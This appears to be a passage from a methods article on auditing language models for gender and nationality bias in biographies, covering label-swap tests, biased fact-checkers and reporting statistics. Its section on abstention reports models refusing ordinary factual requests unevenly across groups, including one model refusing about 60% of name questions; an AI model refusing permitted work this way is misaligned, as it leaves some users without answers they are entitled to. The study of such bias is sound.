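Fang and colleagues applied this method to biographies. They trained Flan-T5, a language model from 2022, on 105,469 WikiBio entries that included a name and a nationality. They added a gender field to each infobox, based on the pronouns in the text. The model then wrote biographies from 2,237 SynthBio infoboxes with the true gender or nationality, with that field hidden, and with a different value in its place.

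They measured two outcomes:

- **Agreement with the input.** A program writes questions from the infobox and checks whether the biography answers them correctly, then writes questions from the biography and checks them against the infobox. This needs no reference text, which is useful because nobody has written one for the altered person.
- **Sentiment.** A dictionary gives about 155,000 words a positive or negative score, and the biography's sentiment is the average over its words.

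Before comparing the texts, the researchers checked whether the model had used the label at all. For gender they looked at pronouns, and for nationality they looked for the name of the nationality or country. The "hidden" column shows how often the text still matched the person's original label:

| Label | True | Hidden | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 99.9% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| Female | 97.2% | 51.4% | 97.8% |
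| Non-binary | 83.7% | 5.7% | 82.4% |
| All genders | 93.6% | 50.9% | 93.1% |
| All nationalities | 80.4% | 68.4% | 45.9% |

With the gender field hidden, the model still produced gendered texts. The gender was correct for almost all the men but only half the women, probably because most of the biographies in the training data were about men.

Replacing gender worked well, but replacing nationality often failed. The nationality check is also easier to pass with the true label, because other facts in the input can match it. A text that mentions a death in "Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan" counts as Kyrgyzstani even if the model ignored the nationality field. When that field is changed to "Swedish", the other facts don't help the text pass.

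Fang and colleagues therefore kept only replacement nationalities that appeared in more than 75% of the texts. Six of the 40 met this threshold: Swedish, Greenlandic, Chinese, Laotian, Samoan and South African. South African was the only replacement label for Africa, and "American" fell just short at 74.0%. The results may not hold for nationalities that the model often left out, such as Kenyan (23.4%) or Qatari (3.0%).

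#### What changed with the label

Texts written with the label "male" agreed less with the infobox than texts written with "female". The article illustrates this with men's infoboxes, but its table of significant differences includes this comparison for women's and non-binary people's infoboxes, not for men's.

Changing only the gender label had almost no effect on the sentiment of the generated texts. Switching between "male" and "female" made a significant difference only for non-binary people's infoboxes. The other facts in the infobox mattered more: when every label was "male", sentiment still differed depending on whether those facts came from a man, a woman or a non-binary person. The facts include the person's name, so the label was never the only sign of gender.

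Changing the nationality had no consistent effect. The label "South African" changed the sentiment of texts based on facts about European or Asia–Pacific people, compared with the other labels, but no label made a significant difference when the facts were about African people.

The largest difference was in length, which the study treated as secondary. With true gender labels, biographies averaged 156 words for men, 56 for women and 44 for non-binary people. Longer texts leave more room for invented facts, which could explain the men's lower agreement, though length and agreement were unrelated among the men's texts. These averages compare different people, so they do not prove that the label caused the gap. In both published examples, however, the "male" version is much longer than the "female" one.

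The study may also have missed small effects, because its significance tests treated the two versions of an infobox as if they described unrelated people. Comparing the versions as pairs would have been more precise.

### One wrestler with three labels

One of the published examples is Alibek Kulibaliev, a fictional male wrestler from Kyrgyzstan. After a swap, most of the infobox still points to the old identity:

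| Field | Value | What it still suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Alibek Kulibaliev | A man from Central Asia |
| Places of birth and death | Kirovskoe and Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan | Kyrgyzstan |
| National team | Kyrgyzstan | Kyrgyzstan |
| Citizenship | Russian | Russia or the Soviet Union |
| University | Ivano-Frankivsk | Ukraine |
| Height and weight | 6 ft 3 in, 286 lb | A man |
| Olympic gold medals | 1972 to 1988 | A man, since women's wrestling joined the Olympics in 2004 |

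With the original labels, the model wrote more than 100 words about "a russian wrestler" and invented a spell in the "kashmir" national team. With the gender changed to "female", it wrote 40 words, which mention a fatal car accident that is not in the infobox and a gold medal in women's freestyle wrestling at the 1972 Olympics, an event that did not exist.

When the nationality was changed to "Swedish", the model described Kulibaliev as "a swedish wrestler" who joined the Russian national team and later returned to Ukraine's. It also added the Russian patronymic "Vladimirovich", as it had in the original version. This text passes the nationality check because it contains the word "swedish", even though its other details hardly fit a Swede.

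The original infobox already has errors, such as a retirement in 1986 followed by a gold medal in 1988. These distort the comparison less because they are in every version.

### Which fields to change

Changing only the gender or nationality field shows the effect of that label, but the other fields may contradict it. The person is more believable if every linked field changes too, but then any of those changes could affect the score. For example, a fully Swedish Kulibaliev would need a new name, birthplace, university and team, and a lower score could be caused by an unfamiliar place name.

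Which fields to change depends on the question. To find out whether the word "female" affects the text, a tester should change only that word and the pronouns. To find out how well a system writes about Swedes with similar careers, the tester should also change the linked fields, using several sets of Swedish details so that the result doesn't depend on a single name or town.

A tester can also run several kinds of swap and compare them. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of how models prioritise emergency patients, does this with gender and names. Adapted to Kulibaliev, its versions would be:

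1. Change the gender and keep the name.
2. Change both the gender and the name.
3. Change only the name, to that of another Kyrgyz man.
4. Remove both the gender and the name.

The third version is a control. If it changes the score as much as the second version does, the tester has no evidence of a gender effect.

Names also carry other information, including age. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) therefore used ten names for each combination of gender and ethnicity, chose first names common among people born in 1985, and gave the women and men the same surnames. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) tests nationality using separate sources of women's and men's names for each country.

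The wording of the request should stay the same too. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that wording associated with women or men affected models' answers more than explicit signs of gender such as names did.

Swaps in running text need careful checking. In an example from *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), a program that replaced words from a list turned Amy's "Bachelor of Science" into Frank's "Spinster of Science". A language model avoided that mistake but changed a bachelor's degree in nursing to a master's. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences had different numbers of words. That check would miss a one-word error like this, so comparing the texts word by word is safer.

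Swaps also work badly for famous people. *Counter-GAP* (2023) counts a historical figure with the opposite gender as an invalid example because the swap contradicts common knowledge. If an infobox labels Marie Curie "male", a model may still describe her as a woman based on its training data, so fictional people are a better choice.

### Whether gender can be separated from a life

One objection is that gender and nationality affect a whole life, so changing one word does not produce the same person with a different gender. A woman born in Kyrgyzstan in 1947 could not have had Kulibaliev's Olympic career. The model may have produced strange text because the input described an impossible person, not because it described a woman.

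In practice, researchers accept part of this objection. Rickman removed care records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, and *EQUITRIAGE* made no pairs from 22 cases involving conditions such as pregnancy or prostate complaints. These exclusions make the pairs more comparable but also remove many of the cases in which gender matters most.

Paired tests are still useful despite this objection, because they measure how a system behaves. A developer can find out what a program does when one word changes without knowing how Kulibaliev would have lived as a woman. But the tests measure only the effect of that word, not differences that arise because women and men have had different careers or because people have written less about women.

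Swapping in both directions helps separate the effect of the label from the effect of a mismatch. Suppose the score is 6 points lower with "female" than with "male" on men's infoboxes, but 2 points higher on women's. If a mismatched label lowers the score by the same amount in both cases, the effect of "female" is the average of the two changes, −2 points, and the effect of a mismatch is to lower the score by half the difference between them, 4 points. Testing only men's infoboxes would make the effect of "female" look three times as large.

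For the non-binary people in SynthBio, "male" and "female" are both replacements, so a mismatch should affect both versions. Yet the output's agreement with the input differed significantly between the two labels. This is the best evidence in Fang and colleagues' study that the label itself matters, although some of the names may fit one gender better than the other.

### Paired tests of newer models

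Recent paired tests mostly use reference letters, résumés and summaries instead of biographies. An important difference between these tests is how much detail the model has to make up beyond what the input provides.

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, asked three models, all now old, to write biographies given only a name, gender, race and occupation. All three used more "agentic" language for men, meaning that they described men more often than women as leading or achieving things, and less often as helping others. Telling the models to avoid bias reduced overall bias in the biographies from GPT-3.5 and Mistral but increased it in those from Llama 3.

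Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, they used 16 women's and 16 men's names and generated almost 17,300 résumés per gender. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, Walsh reports in an article for the University of California, and gave them less work experience. An infobox with a birth date would give the model much less opportunity to introduce this kind of bias.

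With more detailed inputs, some models show little or no difference. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 thirty pairs of prompts about applicants for surgical training. The letters for "Hannah" and "Eric" were about equally long and had nearly the same share of agentic words (2.11% and 2.15%). By contrast, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review, cites a study in which GPT-3.5 used significantly more agentic words for men. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is only weak evidence that newer models are less biased.

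Mao and colleagues found that Hannah's letters had more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. When they called every applicant "Alex" and changed only the pronouns, those differences disappeared, but women's letters now had more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal". They tested 30 measures in each round, so chance alone would produce one or two significant results per round. None of the four differences would pass a standard correction for 30 tests, but 30 pairs are too few to rule out small effects.

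For *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues wrote four short biographies of students and made a male and a female version of each, changing only names and pronouns. They then had Llama 3.3 write career plans for the students, instructing it to rely only on each student's experience and skills. On average, 61.0% of the sentences about men and 59.1% of those about women were agentic, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap might be larger with an ordinary request that lacks this instruction. When the researchers instead instructed the model to follow gender stereotypes, the women's figure fell to 28.8% and the men's hardly changed.

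A model can treat men and women differently even when the input is detailed. Rickman made female and male versions of 617 real care records and had several models summarise them. Llama 3 showed no significant differences by gender, but Gemma, a Google model from 2024, used about 5% more words about physical health for men. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". The models almost never invented diagnoses, so the gap came mainly from what Gemma left out of the women's summaries. A biography system could also leave out a woman's prizes or publications, and measuring factual precision would not detect the omission.

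A measure's scores can change with the gender in the text. Before scoring any summaries, Rickman ran three sentiment programs on the paired records and dropped one because it gave different scores to texts that were identical apart from gender. This check takes little effort and would also be useful for the program that measures agreement with an infobox.

#### Differences that common measures miss

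Leininger and colleagues used a broader test, asking whether a program could guess the original name's gender from the rest of the text. They combined 30 real job-seekers' profiles with 40 German and Turkish names and had several models write German résumés. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered words. The program learned from some profiles and made its guesses on others, so it could not succeed by memorising a career. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time:

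| Model | Women or men | German or Turkish names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

The main clue to gender was the noun the models used for the person. They tended to call women *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a skilled worker, while for men GPT-4o-mini preferred the gendered *Fachmann* and Gemini preferred *Profi*. This difference may come mostly from the German language rather than from the models valuing women less. The program also looked only at single words, so it could have missed differences in phrasing between texts with German and Turkish names.

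Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, search for differences without choosing a measure in advance. They have models write thousands of stories that vary the characters' identities and settings, list each character's traits, and look for traits that are unusually common for one group. A search this wide will turn up some differences by chance, so a tester should check any difference it finds on a new set of pairs.

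## Scoring each group fairly and reporting the results

Scores can be unfair even when the test set is balanced, because Wikipedia may cover one group in less detail than another, and the program that checks the claims may make different mistakes about each. Factual precision also leaves out everyone the model declines to write about, which can hide a large gap between groups.

### When the source is too short

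A short source lowers a score by a predictable amount. If *t* is the share of claims that are true and *c* is the share of true claims that the source covers, then

measured precision = *t* × *c*

as long as the checker makes no other mistakes. Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true for both women and men, but the source covers 95% of the true claims about men and only 80% of those about women. The model then scores 76% on men and 64% on women, although it is equally accurate about both.

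Min and colleagues looked up rejected claims about rare people and found that about a tenth were true. That share should rise as models improve. Suppose the checker's source is missing 10% of a model's true claims. If 40% of the model's claims are false, about 13% of the rejected claims are true. If only 5% are false, about two-thirds of the rejected claims are true. With a recent model, a difference in scores between groups could therefore come mostly from what the source leaves out.

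Shafayat and colleagues tested how much the source article affects automatic scores, using 157 people whose biographies human checkers had already scored. They replaced each person's English Wikipedia article with a translated article from another language and compared the automatic scores with the human ones. French, Spanish and German articles gave smaller errors than Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones, and the error grew steadily as the articles got shorter.

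Combining articles from several languages made the automatic scores more accurate. With several Asian languages, the scores were off by about 20 points, less than with one Asian language alone. With several European languages, or all the languages except English, the error was close to zero. But these people all had English articles, so other editions probably covered them fairly well too. Shafayat and colleagues had no solution for people whose only article is a short one in a single language.

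Translating the model's output can also distort scores. When Shafayat and colleagues put texts with known scores through their translation step, the automatic score was 4.0 points too low for Chinese and 1.4 points too high for Spanish. About 5 points of the 15-point gap between the scores of GPT-4's Spanish and Chinese biographies of national leaders could therefore come from the scoring.

Giving a fact-checking model better sources may help more than switching to a better model. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) had three models judge 600 news claims, 100 from each of six regions. The models were less accurate on claims from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East than on those from North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Access to Wikipedia widened this gap. When the researchers supplied the article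 that settled the claim, accuracy rose above 98%.

A tester should let the checker use every Wikipedia language edition that covers the person, as well as the wider web. Counting claims that the source contradicts separately from claims it doesn't mention also helps. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's rejected claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13 of them. If biographies of women contain more unmentioned claims than those of men but no more contradicted ones, short articles are a likely cause. But invented claims about little-known people also tend to go unmentioned, so somebody has to look up a sample of the unmentioned claims.

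### When the checker is biased

Three of the automatic checkers that Min and colleagues tried accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect, is Nigerian. The researchers attribute the error to an association between the name and the nationality. One of the three checkers had been given passages from Oboh's Wikipedia article. A checker with this bias gives a model credit for guessing nationality from names, which hides the model's mistakes about people whose names suggest a country other than their own.

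A checker can be accurate on average and still misstate the gap between groups. Min and colleagues' best automatic scores were within 2 points of the human ones, but this compares averages over the whole set, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a checker scores women 3 points too low and men 3 points too high, the average for a set with equal numbers of each is right, but the gap is wrong by 6 points.

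A checker can also make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. On 44 biographies, Shafayat and colleagues' checker gave an average score of 64.0%, close to the human average of 62.6%. But the standard deviation of its scores was 12.7 points, compared with 23.8 for the human scores, so it probably overrated the worst biographies and underrated the best. If it shrank gaps between groups in the same proportion, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 5.

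#### Models used as judges

Newer studies disagree about how much gender and race affect a model's judgments. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) added "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the better answer in each pair. Across 18 judges, the sentence about gender overturned 8.9% to 35.2% of previously correct verdicts, and the sentence about race overturned 12.7% to 55.0%. These figures probably overstate the effect of identity, because any irrelevant opening sentence might make an answer look worse.

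In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by labelling one answer as a man's and the other as a woman's, then swapping the labels. The swap made at most a 6-point difference to how often each of six judges chose the first answer, with no consistent direction. Labels for Black and White authors also had small, mixed effects. Other labels strongly affected the same judges' choices. Calling one author educated and the other uneducated shifted one judge's choices by 74 points. With 100 pairs per test, the study could have missed small gender effects.

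Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, asked six models whether 8,243 political statements were true, and changed only the speaker's job title, for example from "Assemblyman" to "Assemblywoman". Between 6.5% and 23.6% of the verdicts changed. Some would probably have changed if the researchers had repeated the same question, because the models' answers were partly random. Most of the changes also cancelled out, so error rates for male and female speakers differed by less than 3 points. Some models were stricter with men and others with women.

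When comparing groups, only the changes that do not cancel out matter much. The rest add noise, which a larger sample reduces. All three studies varied the author or speaker, but in a biography the gender is the subject's, so the effects could differ. Since the direction of the bias depends on the model, no standard correction will work, and testers have to measure their own checker's bias.

#### Measures that compare meaning

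Some automatic measures use a language model to compare the meaning of two texts instead of counting shared words. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) found more social bias in these measures than in traditional ones, for gender, race and four other attributes. *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2022) used texts with the gender swapped and found that such measures gave the male versions higher scores.

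The problem also affects programs that score translations. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 of them on translations from English into eight languages, partly with sentences from Wikipedia. When the English did not reveal a person's gender, most programs scored the masculine translation higher. When the sentence made the gender clear, ten of the 11 still chose the wrong form 1.13 to 1.81 times as often for women as for men.

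Names can also affect similarity scores more than content does. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, wrote three stories. Alejandro feeds an injured bird in the first, Jelani feeds it in the second, and Alejandro eats it in the third. Thirteen of 14 programs rated the two Alejandro stories as more alike than the two about feeding the bird. A false biography with the right name could therefore score well. They recommend removing names before comparing texts. In a biography, however, a wrong country or employer is an error, so the tester should check those details separately.

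### When the model declines to answer

Suppose a model writes biographies of 90 out of 100 men but only 60 out of 100 women, declining the rest, and its factual precision is 70% for both groups. The precision scores show no gap. But if each biography contains 30 claims, users get an average of 18.9 true claims and 8.1 false ones per man they ask about, compared with 12.6 true and 5.4 false per woman. A low answer rate is not necessarily a fault, because declining can be the right choice when a model knows little about someone.

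The model may know less about the women even though its precision is equal for both groups, because the 60 women it wrote about are probably the ones it knows best. If it had scored 40% on everyone it declined to write about, its precision on the full set would have been 67% for men and 58% for women. A tester can estimate full-set precision by rerunning the test with an instruction to always answer.

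Abstention rates vary widely between models. When Min and colleagues tested 12 models on 500 people, individual models wrote about 67% to 100% of them. *NameBERT* (2026) looked for differences by name origin using 1,041 factual questions whose answers are people's names. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 60% of the questions, so the analysis concentrated on GPT-4o, whose accuracy varied substantially between groups.

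The rates can also vary between groups, as Rhue and colleagues found with company founders. Other tasks show uneven refusals too:

- *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which concerns refusals on safety grounds, found some of the lowest rates for Americans, Canadians and the French. Rates were high for Chinese people and Iranians with GPT-4o, and for Ethiopians and Congolese people with a Llama model.
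- In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026), a small Llama model was more likely to refuse questions about countries in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America, and about island countries in Oceania.
- *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) found that abstentions were concentrated on questions about non-binary people.

None of these studies used biographies, so they don't show how large a gap would be in a biography test. They are still a good reason to publish the answer rate for every group. Testers also need a rule for scoring replies that say little is known about the person and then add a few vague sentences. The study of safety refusals counts partial refusals separately, which would work for biographies too.

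### What to report

1. State the target distribution, where the people came from and on what date, and how you assigned gender and nationality. Include the number of unknowns.
2. For every group and cell, give the number of people, the share the model wrote about, the average number of claims and the factual precision.
3. Give an interval for each score, and calculate it from the number of people, not claims. A model that confuses someone with a namesake gets many claims wrong at once, so 3,000 claims about 100 people are much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent ones.
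4. List the comparisons before scoring, and correct for their number.
5. Have people check a random sample of biographies from each group, including the claims that the checker accepted. They should search beyond the checker's source, or they will repeat its omissions.
6. Score everything again with a second checker and say whether the gaps change. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) charts errors by gender and race for each pairing of answering model and checking model, which is a good format to copy.

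For answer rates, the Wilson interval is safer than the usual margin of error. If a model answers about a share *p* of *n* people, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. If the model answers about all ten people in a cell, the usual formula gives 100% with no uncertainty, while Wilson's gives 72% to 100%.

A correction is necessary because 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap when no real gaps exist. Chalehchaleh and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the *p*-values (each the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance) from smallest to largest. With *m* comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. At the first failure, the tester stops and treats that gap and all the remaining ones as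 unproven.

The hand-checked sample can also correct the scores:

corrected score = automatic score + average of (human score − automatic score) in the sample

In Shafayat and colleagues' data, the difference between the two scores had a standard deviation of about 13 points. With that much variation, checking 50 biographies gives a correction with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Checking them would cost about $200 at the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid.

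#### An example with invented numbers

This table shows invented results for the 800-person set with two genders and four regions. The margins assume a standard deviation of 20 points, and the totals weight each region equally.

| Group | People | Answered (95% interval) | Claims per biography | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, women | 100 | 62% (52–71) | 24 | 65 ± 5.0 |
| Africa, men | 100 | 81% (72–87) | 29 | 71 ± 4.4 |
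| Asia and Oceania, women | 100 | 74% (65–82) | 28 | 72 ± 4.6 |
| Asia and Oceania, men | 100 | 87% (79–92) | 30 | 74 ± 4.2 |
| Americas, women | 100 | 90% (83–94) | 32 | 79 ± 4.1 |
| Americas, men | 100 | 94% (88–97) | 34 | 80 ± 4.0 |
| Europe, women | 100 | 91% (84–95) | 32 | 80 ± 4.1 |
| Europe, men | 100 | 95% (89–98) | 35 | 81 ± 4.0 |
| All women | 400 | 79% (75–83) | 29 | 74.0 ± 2.2 |
| All men | 400 | 89% (86–92) | 32 | 76.5 ± 2.1 |

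Suppose the tester planned ten comparisons of women and men: the answer rate and the precision, overall and in each region. The three smallest *p*-values are all for answer rates:

| Gap in answer rate | *p*-value | Must be below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 10 points | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | Significant |
| Africa, 19 points | 0.003 | 0.0056 | Significant |
| Asia and Oceania, 13 points | 0.020 | 0.0063 | Unproven |

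The tester can conclude that the model declines to write about women more often than about men, both overall and in Africa. The gap in Asia and Oceania would have been significant at the usual 5% threshold if tested alone, but it is not significant after the correction. It may still be real, and a larger sample from that region could show whether it is.

The overall gap in precision between women and men is 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.0. A gap of more than about 6 points is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible, and this result applies only to the people the model wrote about. The difference in the number of supported claims users receive is much larger. Multiplying the answer rate, the number of claims and the precision gives about 10 supported claims for each African woman in the set and 17 for each African man.

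Precision is 12.5 points lower for Africa than for Europe, a gap far too large to be chance. But suppose people check 50 biographies from each region and find that the automatic scores were 7 points too low for Africans and 1 point too low for Europeans. The corrected gap is then 6.5 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Scoring errors caused almost half of the original gap, and the rest might be chance, so the tester should have more biographies checked before saying that the model is less accurate about Africans.

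The overall precision is 75.3 if every cell counts equally and 73.6 if the regions are weighted by population, so the tester has to say which figure is the headline score. Readers can't tell from the table why the model declines more often for women, because the cells don't separate people by fame and the women in the set may be less well known than the men.
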